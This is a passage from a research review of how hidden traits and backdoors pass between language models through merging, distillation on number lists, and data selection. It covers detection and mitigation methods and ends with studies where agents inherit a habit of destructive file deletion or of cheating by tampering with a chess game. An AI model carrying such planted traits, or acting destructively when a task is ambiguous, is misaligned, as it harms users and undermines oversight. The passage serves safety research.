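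Chen and colleagues also compared merging methods on Llama 2, using a score that combines accuracy with resistance to the backdoor. Plain averaging and SLERP both scored 91.4, as expected for such similar methods, and TIES scored 87.4. The conversational backdoor still succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time after merging with TIES, against 10.5 per cent after plain averaging. Arora and colleagues also found TIES weaker than averaging when the clean models were trained on other datasets. TIES preserves changes that only one parent made, which may explain both results, though neither team tested this.

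Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless material, such as school mathematics, can unintentionally make it more willing to answer harmful requests. Merging the whole model with a safer one restores some refusals but loses some of its skill at mathematics. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) therefore merged only the layers where fine-tuning appeared to have weakened the safety training.

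To find these layers, they subtract the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's, layer by layer. The difference V represents the chat model's safety training, although it also contains everything else the model learned in chat training. They multiply the fine-tune's change in each layer by VVᵀ/‖V‖, which emphasises the part of the change that lies along V, and compute the cosine similarity between the original change and the result. If the similarity is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, they mix that layer with the same layer of a safe adapter, trained on harmful requests paired with safe replies. They leave the other layers unchanged.

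| Model | Harmful answers, original (%) | After fine-tuning on mathematics (%) | After SafeMERGE (%) | Mathematics score, before and after SafeMERGE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 27.4 and 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 78.2 and 78.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 70.1 and 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 77.0 and 78.4 |

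Three of the four models ended up safer than before fine-tuning. Dilution back towards the original cannot explain that, so the adapter's extra safety training must have contributed. The choice of layers also mattered. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by how far they had moved instead of by direction, Llama 3.1's mathematics score fell to 42.1 per cent and its rate of harmful answers fell only to 17.4 per cent. When they merged all of the fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 with its original chat model, the mathematics score dropped from 77.0 to 65.7 per cent, and 17.7 per cent of answers were still harmful.

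An automated classifier judged which answers were harmful, and a second classifier gave similar trends. The greater limitation for other flaws is that anyone using the method must know a lot in advance. Djuhera and colleagues knew which behaviour had deteriorated, could train an adapter to correct it, and had two versions of each model whose difference contained the desired trait. Someone who suspects that a downloaded model has an unknown flaw has none of these advantages, and would have to dilute the flaw by merging the model with others of independent origin.

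### Weaknesses that all the parents share

Lethe depends on a sound pretrained model, because the customer makes the clean model used in the merge from it. If the backdoor were in the pretrained model, both merged models would have it, and no mixing proportion would reduce it.

In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation, merges of safe models. They fine-tuned six chat models on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and programming, then merged the fine-tunes of each model. All the merges refused plainly worded harmful requests, but merges from the same starting model shared a weakness that let an attacker get past those refusals. The same attack was much less effective on merges from a different starting model. Zhe and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the shared pretrained model and that merging exposes it.

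The researchers' evidence for a common origin is good, but it doesn't show that the flaw came from pretraining. The starting models had already gone through chat training, which could have introduced it. The individual fine-tunes were also substantially less vulnerable than the merges, so copying alone doesn't fully explain the merges' weakness. Merging may have weakened the refusals that hid the flaw, or the attack may have worked better on merges because the researchers developed it on them.

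Zhe and colleagues also tried Hammoud and colleagues' safety-aware merging as a defence. In three of the model families, it lowered the attack's success rate from 66–78 per cent to 63–74 per cent. Choosing each parent's share more carefully can favour a sound parent over a flawed one, but here every parent came from the same starting model.

Adding parents therefore doesn't always dilute a flaw. If an enthusiast averages five fine-tunes by five different people, and all five descend from a flawed Alder, the merge keeps the flaw in full rather than shrinking it to a fifth. To find this out, the enthusiast needs each parent's lineage, which uploaders often leave out, although researchers can sometimes recover a merge's parents from its weights.

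## Preferences passed on through number sequences

Filtering a teacher's text does not fully protect a distilled student, because subliminal learning can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. Researchers mostly study the effect with a preference for a particular animal as the trait, which is harmless and easy to measure, and lists of numbers as the text, which have no obvious connection to animals.

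### The owl experiment

Alex Cloud and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *Nature* in April 2026. They created a "teacher" model by giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a system prompt saying it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers with up to ten more, each with at most three digits, and discarded every reply that contained anything besides numbers in the requested format.

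The student was a second copy of the same model, without the teacher's prompt. The researchers fine-tuned it on the remaining lists, so its training data didn't mention animals. They then asked for its favourite animal in many wordings. Training on any number lists might change the answer, so they also trained a control student on lists from a teacher with no favourite. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the control.

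The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. A student trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. Cloud and colleagues could not explain the mechanism.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B, because outsiders can no longer fine-tune the GPT-4.1 models. Each teacher wrote 30,000 replies, and the researchers kept 10,000 after filtering. They also added actors and politicians as favourites, and chess moves as an alternative to numbers.

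The effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, whatever the trait or task. In the most striking case, a Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals, and number sequences transmitted preferences better than chess moves did.

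However, Qwen students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The way the researchers measured preferences may partly explain this. In these Qwen students, the share of proper answers to the animal questions fell from about 99 per cent to about 50 per cent. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that many students reply "Qwen" when they must name a favourite animal in one word, but mention the teacher's animal when answering everyday requests. A test that counts only one-word answers would miss those preferences.

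The trait transferred more strongly as Van der Weijden and colleagues shortened the numbers from three digits to two and then one. They had expected the opposite, since shorter numbers leave the teacher fewer choices. They also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control's. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so it would have been almost useless as a filter.

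### Why a shared starting point matters

Some algebra shows why copies of one model should be especially prone to this. Let the student have weights w and the teacher w + d, where d is a small change that includes the trait. Let J be a table of sensitivities, which records how much each output on the training inputs changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If training reduces the squared difference between the two sets of outputs, one step of size η moves the student's weights by

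Δ = η JᵀJd.

The product of this movement with d is positive if the student moves towards the teacher and negative if it moves away:

d · Δ = η dᵀJᵀJd = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length is never negative, so a small imitation step cannot move the student away from the teacher, regardless of what the training inputs are about. The product is zero only if both models already give the same outputs on those inputs.

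For example, suppose a model has only two weights, and the second sets the strength of its preference for owls. Teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and further training moves the teacher to (0.3, 0.4). The number lists depend only on the sum of the weights, which is 0.7 for the teacher and 0 for the student. Here J is (1, 1) and JᵀJd is (0.7, 0.7), so a step of size 0.5 takes the student to (0.35, 0.35). The student's sum now matches the teacher's, and its owl weight has risen by 0.35, although no training example depended on that weight alone.

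A student trained on the same lists might have a different internal arrangement, in which the numbers depend on the first weight minus the second. It fits 0.7 with weights of 0.35 and −0.35, so it imitates the teacher just as well but acquires the opposite trait.

The guarantee covers only the student's overall movement, so a single trait can still move away from the teacher's. If both models' lists depended on the first weight minus half the second, the same step would take the student to (0.05, −0.025), which is slightly closer to the teacher overall but further from it on owls. This effect could contribute to the reversals in Qwen, though nobody has tested it there.

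*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a stronger result for a small network that classifies handwritten digits and has extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns the digits, while the student learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, yet the student ends up recognising digits much better than chance. If the teacher took a single training step from the starting point it shares with the student, copying either moves the student towards the correct digit or leaves it unchanged. Over many steps, the two models' sensitivities diverge and other training examples interfere, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly, although part of the effect still helps the student.

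The algebra also assumes that teacher and student have different weights. In the owl experiment, the teacher was the same model with an added prompt, so the weights were identical and d was zero. The argument must instead be about how the prompt changes the model's activations, which can be modeled as adding a steering vector.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) directly tested the role of the shared start, using teachers that had learned their preference through fine-tuning. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small model that its makers pretrained repeatedly with different random starting weights or a different order of training data. They measured how much more probable the favourite animal became in the student than in a matched control, and counted the runs in which a student beat every control.

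| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control (%) | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97 | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47 | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

In Pythia, shared starting weights help transfer a great deal but aren't necessary. In OLMo, another model family, the median gain was 9.6 points when the teacher and student were the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 points for the other combinations, with no advantage for pairs that shared only their starting weights. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so they may overstate the risk in ordinary distillation.

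In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Hadley and Gultepe offer a way to reconcile these results with the algebra. They argue that teacher and student must share the internal structures that connect a bias to a pattern of numbers. Two networks would need nearly the same initial weights to share these structures, unless training on similar data produces them anyway. The small gains between unrelated models suggest that such training sometimes does. Other teams have also passed preferences between model families through filtered ordinary text, which can carry faint hints that number lists can't.

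Tang and colleagues also found that some versions of a model pass on preferences well but acquire them poorly. One partly trained version of Pythia passed its preference on to later versions more strongly than to itself. Testing a model only on a copy of itself therefore cannot show that it won't pass a preference to other models. Ministral, for instance, acquired almost nothing from its own lists, but that doesn't show what another model would acquire from them.

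### Explanations based on tokens

A shared start explains why a student moves towards its teacher, but how a list of numbers can carry a preference for owls is still disputed. One proposal is *token entanglement*, a coupling between unrelated tokens at the model's output. The model stores a vector u for every token and scores the token by the dot product of u and the final activations h. Because h may have only a few thousand dimensions while the vocabulary has more than a hundred thousand tokens, the token vectors cannot all be independent. *Was It Owl a Dream* describes how this shortage of dimensions couples the tokens.

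If a prompt about owls shifts h by a small amount ε in the direction of the owl vector, the score of a number n changes by

ε uₙ · u_owl.

When this product is positive, the number becomes slightly more likely. Conversely, training that raises the score of n by shifting h along uₙ also raises the score of "owl". In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues looked for such numbers by prompting a model to love an animal and observing which number tokens became more probable. These entangled tokens usually have low probabilities, so Zur and colleagues suggested that removing improbable tokens from the data might stop the transfer.

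Entanglement may contribute, but it cannot be the main cause. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer continued when they trained students without the entangled tokens. A general boost to the word "cat" would also make a model more likely to say "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that cat-loving students never do this.

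Schrodi and colleagues proposed *divergence tokens* as the explanation instead. A teacher that prefers cats and one that prefers owls will continue most lists in the same way, but at a few positions their most likely next numbers differ. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that leaving out those positions during training eliminates the effect.

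This finding narrows down where the information is. The location is expected, because positions where all the teachers agree reveal little about any one teacher's favourite. But the finding doesn't explain how a different number at one position makes a student like cats.

The part of the data that carries a preference may also vary between models. Some models seem to pass on much of a preference through how often they use each number, while others depend more on the order and context. When researchers shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's replies, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order, transfer fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies and drew new lists at random with those frequencies. These artificial lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in Pythia, but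 only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

### Steering vectors

Blank and colleagues trace the whole process through activations. A *steering vector* is a direction in a model's activations, and adding it shifts the model's behaviour towards a trait. To find the teacher's vector, they ran a model on number requests with a prompt about loving an animal, ran it again with a neutral prompt, and averaged the difference in activations. For the student's vector, they measured how fine-tuning changed the model's activations under the neutral prompt. The two vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions during training, whereas a control student's similarity to the teacher's vector stayed near 0.1.

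They then removed the vector from a prompted teacher while it wrote its lists, and the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to an unprompted model, its lists passed on the preference. Adding the student's vector to the original model also produced the preference. Resetting the student's activations to their original values along this one direction removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

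These interventions suggest how meaningless numbers can pass on a preference. Adding a "love cats" vector to a model changes what it writes about animals and slightly changes which numbers it chooses. Filtering removes the text about animals but leaves the altered number choices. If the student reproduces those choices by learning the vector, it also acquires the vector's effect on what it writes about animals.

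The earlier algebra fits this account. Let v be the teacher's vector and let J now describe how the number outputs respond to activations. A training step then pushes the activations by a multiple of JᵀJv, whose dot product with v cannot be negative. Blank and colleagues found a small but consistent push along the vector in the training data. The account also explains why transfer between models is weak, since another model's numbers respond differently to a similar vector.

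The theory predicts which traits will pass on. Blank and colleagues derived steering vectors for 16 animals and measured how often each made an untrained model name its animal. In Qwen, this frequency had a correlation of 0.75 with later transfer. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students did not acquire those preferences. The peacock vector made the model name peacocks, but students had not acquired the preference after two passes through the data. They had after ten. Students also learned random vectors, which changed their activations without giving them any recognisable trait.

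Tang and colleagues found the same link between steering and transfer in Pythia, but it disappeared once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference. Steering may therefore predict transfer partly because both depend on that strength.

Another check partly supports the theory. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.63 between the vectors of 30 students and those of their teachers, and on average the students had moved 26 per cent of the way along the teacher's direction. Much of that similarity came from a component shared by all the teachers, whose vectors had a similarity of at least 0.88 with one another. With the shared component removed, each student was still closest to its own teacher, with a similarity of 0.31, compared with −0.15 for the other two teachers in its category.

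Several findings remain unexplained. Resetting the student along its vector left some of the preference in place, and in Qwen, adding the vector did not fully reproduce it. Blank and colleagues could not identify why Gemma learned much less than Qwen.

Some of the failures occurred even though the teacher's lists contained the preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) studied Llama students that hardly changed after ordinary adapter training on biased lists. Adding 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or training only the vectors that represent its input tokens, made the preference appear.

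### Adapters, optimizers and prompts

Blank and colleagues saw transfer only when they trained adapters with an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales each weight's step according to the usual size of its gradients. With plain gradient descent, a few adapter weights had very large gradients that outweighed the small push along the teacher's vector. Nief and colleagues called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. They reported that it was strongest at intermediate ranks (the rank is the width of an adapter's two narrow tables) and disappeared when they trained every weight.

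Later work contradicts both claims of necessity. Tang and colleagues produced transfer in Pythia by training all the weights with plain gradient descent. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) found that adaptive optimizers were not strictly necessary when the teacher was created with a steering vector instead of a prompt.

When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak at intermediate ranks disappeared, and transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87 per cent of the time, while one trained in full did so 3 per cent of the time. Full training also passed on the preference, but only with far more data.

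These differences matter because many developers train adapters. Feng and colleagues suggest that limits on training favour simple solutions. A student with many free weights can fit the lists through many small, unrelated adjustments. A rank-1 adapter has much less freedom, so copying the single shift that produced the lists may be the easiest way to fit them.

The preference can also depend on the student's system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt. The student named wolves 50.4 per cent of the time with that prompt and 12.9 per cent without it, not far above the original model's 8.9 per cent. In tests with other animals, switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. The prompt behaves somewhat like a backdoor trigger, although nobody planted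 it, and a tester who uses a different prompt could miss the preference.

### Students that acquire a neighbouring trait

A tester who looks only for the teacher's trait could also miss a different one in the student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on outputs from teachers that each favoured one of 30 colours, animals or cities, then measured how the probability of all 30 answers changed. In 678 of 900 cases (75.3 per cent), another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. More than half the time, an answer from the same group, such as another shade of red, did.

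A teacher that preferred emerald, for example, could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". With a teacher that preferred vermilion, the probabilities of several reds rose equally at first, but those of "red" and "scarlet" then rose more than the rest. By the end, training had multiplied the probability of "red" by about 54,000 relative to a control, from a tiny starting value, and that of "vermilion" by only 1.2. Such ratios tend to be larger for answers that were rare to begin with, but when Zhao and Zhong ranked answers by final probability, others still often ranked above the teacher's favourite.

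The original model answered "blue" almost 90 per cent of the time, and nearly every colour teacher lowered that figure early in training. Such competition may be another reason why some animals were chosen less often in the reproduction.

Zhao and Zhong used the same data to compare explanations. They added each teacher's vector to an untrained model and measured which answers the model then favoured. In twelve experiments with Qwen, the correlation between these results and the actual pattern of transfer ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. Three measures based on entangled tokens did worse in every experiment, and many of their correlations were close to zero. The comparison favours steering vectors, although a correlation doesn't establish that the vector caused the transfer.

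If flaws pass from teacher to student the way colour preferences do, an auditor who knows that a teacher flatters its users should also test the student for related habits, such as agreeing with false statements. Each of these students started from the same model as its teacher, so the pattern may differ when one company distils another's model.

### Random numbers without a teacher

Training can change a model's favourite animal even when no model wrote the data. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, replaced the teacher's replies with uniformly random numbers from 0 to 999. Fine-tuning the small model Llama-3.2-1B on all of these numbers left its preference for elephants roughly unchanged. The researchers then estimated, for each number in each reply, whether training on it would make "elephant" more or less likely relative to other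 animals. They went back to the original model and fine-tuned it on the same data, but ignored the 27 per cent of numbers estimated to reduce the preference for elephants most.

The share of "elephant" answers rose from 17 to 80 per cent. Ignoring the numbers that favoured elephants most reduced the share to about zero, while ignoring numbers at random made little difference. The same method raised the share for cats from 2 to 54 per cent and for wolves from 4 to 45 per cent, but it barely affected the share for polar bears.

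Selecting among random numbers can pass on a preference. If t is the direction in weight space that makes "elephant" more likely and gᵢ is the weight change from training on number i, then training on that number shifts the preference by gᵢ · t. If five numbers each shift it by +1 and five by −1, the total is zero. Leaving out three of the negative ones raises the total to +3. The remaining numbers are still random draws with no connection to elephants, but the selection has given them a net push toward "elephant".

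In practice, the pushes change during training. Using scores from the untrained model raised the elephant share only to about 25 to 28 per cent, so Long and Paulo had to calculate the scores from a model that had already trained on the random numbers. The useful numbers also differed between models, and even between versions of a model trained the same way from different random starts.

The experiment is preliminary, and Long and Paulo are unsure why it works so well. Even so, its result is hard to explain with theories that begin with a biased teacher, because the experiment had no rival teachers whose predictions could diverge and no steered model to imitate. The effect did not come from just a few numbers. When Long and Paulo ranked the numbers by influence and left out one tenth at a time, the elephant share rose steadily from 1 per cent to 50 per cent across the ranking.

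A trait therefore need not have come from a parent model. A developer's procedure for selecting data could in principle introduce a flaw, and tracing it through earlier models would not find the source. However, Long and Paulo chose the numbers deliberately, and ordinary selection would be far less likely to favor one trait so consistently.

### Detecting and reducing the transfer

Hu and colleagues found a way to read a hidden preference from the data before training a student. Let s\* be the teacher's system prompt. If someone gives the original model another prompt s and measures how badly it predicts the teacher's lists, the expected error is

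L(s) = H + D(s\*, s),

where H is the unavoidable randomness of the lists and D measures how far the outputs under s differ from those under s\*. H is the same for every s, and D is zero when the outputs match. The teacher's own prompt therefore fits the data best, and a search for the best-fitting prompt should lead towards it.

Their method, SALVE, first optimises artificial token vectors to fit the data. It then asks the model to describe these vectors in words and builds a prompt from the sentences that best fit the data. In 18 of 20 runs with Qwen, the resulting prompt named the teacher's animal. GPT-5.4-mini, an ordinary language model, proposed prompts after seeing examples from the data but never named the animal. SALVE also worked on lists that had failed to change the Llama students. When the researchers diluted the biased lists with unrelated numbers, SALVE could still name the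 animal whenever enough biased data remained to affect a student.

SALVE was less reliable when a steering vector rather than a prompt had created the preference. In the number experiments, the researchers also ran the search on the same model that had written the lists. A developer who buys text from a closed model cannot do that, because the search requires access to the model's weights.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, instead changed how the student learns. Their *liminal training* penalizes the student when its output probabilities on the training examples move away from the original model's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty has full weight during the first of three passes through the data, then falls gradually to zero so that the student can learn the task.

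Across five models, ordinary fine-tuning on number lists raised the probability of the teacher's animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and liminal training reduced that rise to 0.2. When the data was worked solutions to mathematics problems, liminal training reduced the rise from 3.32 to 0.85 points. The students' mathematics scores still improved by an average of 22.2 points, nearly as much as the 23.0 points with ordinary training, although Llama 3's gain was 7.3 points smaller than with ordinary training. In Gemma, the most affected model in the mathematics test, the animal's probability still rose by 4.14 points with liminal training, compared with 13.32 with ordinary training.

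The alternatives worked less well. Rewording the requests in the data while keeping the teacher's answers often did not prevent the transfer. Freezing the student's early layers reduced the transfer somewhat but lowered the mathematics score, and stopping training early did not prevent it.

Yanagisawa and colleagues also tested an easily visible trait. A teacher solved mathematics problems in French, and a student trained on its solutions answered English questions in French about 75 per cent of the time, averaged over the training run. Liminal training kept this rate at its original 5.5 per cent, which came mostly from language-detector errors and stray foreign replies. With liminal training, the student scored 51.8 per cent in mathematics, compared with 59.1 per cent with ordinary training and 29.3 per cent before training.

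These results seem to conflict with those of Feng and colleagues, who found that penalising changes to the weights strengthened transfer. Their rank-256 adapter barely acquired the preference from 10,000 lists without such a penalty, but acquired it strongly with one. The two-weight example suggests how both findings could hold. A student can match the teacher's sum of 0.7 with (0.9, −0.2), which makes it dislike owls, or with (0.35, 0.35). A penalty on the squared size of the weights is 0.85 for the first solution and 0.245 for the second, so it favours the second, which transfers the trait. Liminal training instead penalises the change in the sum. If its penalty were as strong as the imitation objective, the student would stop at (0.175, 0.175), with half the trait.

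In that example, the student would go on to reach (0.35, 0.35) once the penalty had faded. Real students may not catch up, and Yanagisawa and colleagues found that a penalty early in training worked better than one at the end. But their main figures average the animal's probability over all of training, so a delay in acquiring the preference would count partly as a reduction. Unlike Feng and colleagues, they also did not retune the learning rate to find the strongest possible transfer.

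Most of this evidence concerns favourite animals. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to pass on misalignment, but could not do so reliably in models of this size, so they had no harmful trait to test the method on. They also did not test tendencies to act in certain ways, such as an agent's habit of deleting files.

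## A deletion habit passed on through harmless agent records

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a preference for destructive actions can pass between agents the way a liking for owls can. They trained a teacher agent to have this preference, recorded its plans for safe tasks, removed every record that named a destructive action, and trained a student on the rest. The student became far more destructive than the untrained model, although part of the increase came from distillation in general.

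### From teacher to student

In the main experiment, the teacher and student both started as the same Llama model with eight billion weights. Both were agents that manage files, accounts and records by calling software tools. To create the teacher, the researchers trained an adapter on 150 deletion tasks. They then collected 400 of the teacher's short plans for 60 safe tasks. The teacher sometimes planned deletions even for these tasks. When asked to record the outcome of an incident review, for example, it planned to delete the review file. A keyword filter removed such plans. A typical remaining plan was to log the results of a load test with a reporting tool. On average, 145 plans remained, about 1,600 words in all, and the student was trained only on these.

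The test consisted of 100 ambiguous tasks in which deletion was possible but not requested. One stated only that an account had unusual login activity. Dang and colleagues ran the whole process with three random seeds and gave each student 500 trials. The students chose a destructive action first in 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent of trials, an average of 35.5 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for the untrained model. With 500 trials per student, each rate is fairly precise, but three training runs give only a rough idea of what another student would do. The first version of *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* reported 100 per cent, compared with 5 per cent, on a test of only 20 tasks.

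The students remained about as capable as the untrained model on general knowledge, science and mathematics tests. They also mostly followed explicit prohibitions. When a task included one, such as a note that an account was under a legal hold, all but one group of students acted destructively in at most 3 per cent of trials. The remaining group did so in 14.1 per cent. The habit therefore appeared mainly when the instructions left the choice open.

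The size of the effect depended on how many other tools were available. With only one neutral alternative, the untrained model chose the destructive option in 77.2 per cent of trials and the students in 82.7 per cent. With five, the rates were 9.2 and 49.9 per cent. A tester who offered very few alternatives could easily miss the difference between the untrained model and the students.

### Separating the habit from the effects of distillation

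As in the owl experiment, training on any teacher's output might change a student, so Dang and colleagues trained two kinds of control student. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a "format-matched" teacher, whose training tasks matched the deletion tasks in number and length but involved reversible actions.

The researchers also tested the students in a simulated environment where tool calls took effect and an agent could investigate before acting.

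| Student's teacher | Destructive first action, single decision (%) | Destructive first action, several steps (%) | Episodes ending in destruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Random harmless tasks | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Format-matched | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Deletion | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

In the single-decision test, even harmless records made students more destructive. The untrained model writes plans of about 65 words with three or four tool calls, while the trained teachers write about ten words and usually make one call. Their students learn to immediately take a single action, which sometimes happens to be destructive. When the agents could investigate first, the control students behaved much like the untrained model.

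The rise in destructive first actions can be split into a general part and a part specific to the trait:

student − untrained = (control − untrained) + (student − control).

In the several-step test, the format-matched control accounts for 1.7 of the 21.7 percentage point rise, so nearly all of the rise (20.0 points) is specific to the deletion teacher. In the single-decision test, the random control accounts for 15.2 of the 34.3 points.

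The format-matched control may not be neutral, because students can also learn a preference for reversible actions. In another test, students of a teacher with that preference chose a reversible action in 82.7 per cent of tasks that called for deletion, compared with 1.0 per cent for the untrained model. The filter had not removed reversible actions from their training data, so the students may simply have imitated them. But the choice of control hardly affects the estimate for first actions in the several-step test, because the two control students scored 4.9 and 5.1 per cent.

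### Other models and other tools

The evidence for transfer to another model family is much weaker. When Dang and colleagues trained three Qwen students with seven billion weights on the Llama teacher's records, the students chose destruction in 35.4, 3.6 and 37.4 per cent of trials. The Qwen model had done so in 16.2 per cent of trials before this training, so one student became less destructive. The average increase was 9.3 points, which is smaller than its standard error of about 11 points (the standard deviation between seeds, 19.0 points, divided by √3). A weaker effect would be unsurprising, since the two models do not share a starting point, which helps a student move towards its teacher.

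Results also varied among smaller Llama students. Those with three billion weights, trained on the larger teacher's records, scored 28.0, 21.8 and 0.0 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent before training.

Dang and colleagues also tested a preference for chmod, a command that changes who may use a file, over alternatives that can do the same job. In four of five teacher-student combinations, students used chmod first more often than untrained models did. The tests used only 20 tasks, so they give a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

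On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, Dang and colleagues tested a more dangerous habit, using "chmod 777", which gives every user full access to a file. They replaced this setting throughout the training records, but the student still used it in its first permission command in 2 of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions (7.7 per cent). The untrained model never did so in 85 such tasks. If the models were equally likely to choose the setting, both cases would fall among the student's 26 tasks about 5 per cent of the time. The researchers had only one evaluation run and don't base their claim on this result.

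Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found better evidence that tendencies to act can pass on. In *Beyond Owls*, they used a steering vector to make a teacher cheat in a chess environment where an agent can win only by tampering with the game, then trained three students on the teacher's number lists. The students tried to cheat in 62.5, 62.5 and 50.0 per cent of episodes, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model and at most 7.3 per cent for controls trained on other number lists. Each rate comes from only 64 episodes, but the results agree much more closely across seeds than in the deletion experiment. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token as well as its text, which may have helped the tendency pass on.

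The placement of the adapters may also have strengthened the deletion effect. Dang and colleagues' main experiment trained adapters only on the attention layers, the parts of a model that combine information from different positions in the text. When Dubiński and colleagues used this restriction to pass on letter-counting skill, the students' accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. With adapters on all the main layers, it reached only 44.1 per cent. They note that the restriction is not standard practice, so ordinary distillation might pass on less. However, Nief and colleagues found no transfer of animal preferences through number lists in Llama 3.1, so agent records may carry some traits that number lists do not.

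### Could the filter carry the signal?

Dang and colleagues looked in the surviving records for what passed on the habit. A simple word-counting classifier could perfectly separate the deletion teacher's plans from the original model's, mostly by their brief, command-like style. That style doesn't explain the transfer, because the control teachers wrote the same way and their students seldom chose destruction first when they could investigate. The visible actions don't explain it either. In the surviving records, the deletion teacher used less consequential tools, on average, than the format-matched teacher, so copying those choices should have made the student more cautious.

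The filter itself might be responsible. It removed a large share of the deletion teacher's records but almost none of the control teachers', so the prompts that remained depended on where the deletion teacher had tried to destroy something.

| Training run | Records removed (%) | Records left (approximate) | Prompts left, of 60 | Student's destructive first actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84 | 64 | 22 | 59.8 |
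| Second | 39 | 244 | 52 | 8.8 |
| Third | 68 | 128 | 38 | 37.8 |

The most destructive student had the fewest training records. In eight of ten conditions, students tended to be more destructive when fewer records survived the filter, but chance could produce this pattern (p = 0.109). It also has a simpler explanation: a teacher with a stronger habit loses more records to the filter and may pass on more of the habit through those that remain.

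Selection alone can plant a trait, as the experiment with random numbers and elephants showed. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, did this with existing text. They scored each response r to a prompt p by how much a system prompt s describing the trait made it more likely:

score = log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p).

As with the random numbers, many small positive scores can add up to a strong push towards the trait. For data that pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, the researchers subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred one's and kept the pairs with the largest differences. Models trained on these pairs could acquire a preference, or start answering in a language that was absent from the data, and the same selection worked across model families. Aden-Ali and colleagues caution that selection may work less well on ordinary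 fine-tuning data, the kind Dang and colleagues used.

A keyword filter also selects records differently: it discards the most openly destructive ones, so one might expect the rest to push the student away from destruction. A direct test would be to train a student on a control teacher's records for only the prompts that survived the filter. If that student also became destructive, the choice of prompts would be enough to pass on the habit.

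Results from larger models suggest that heavy selection was not the main cause, because the filter kept most of the records and every student still became more destructive after training. Students with 14 billion weights chose destruction first in 33.1 per cent of trials, up from 3.8 per cent before training. For those with 32 billion weights, the rate rose from 6.6 to 22.8 per cent. Selection may still have contributed to the results in the smaller models.

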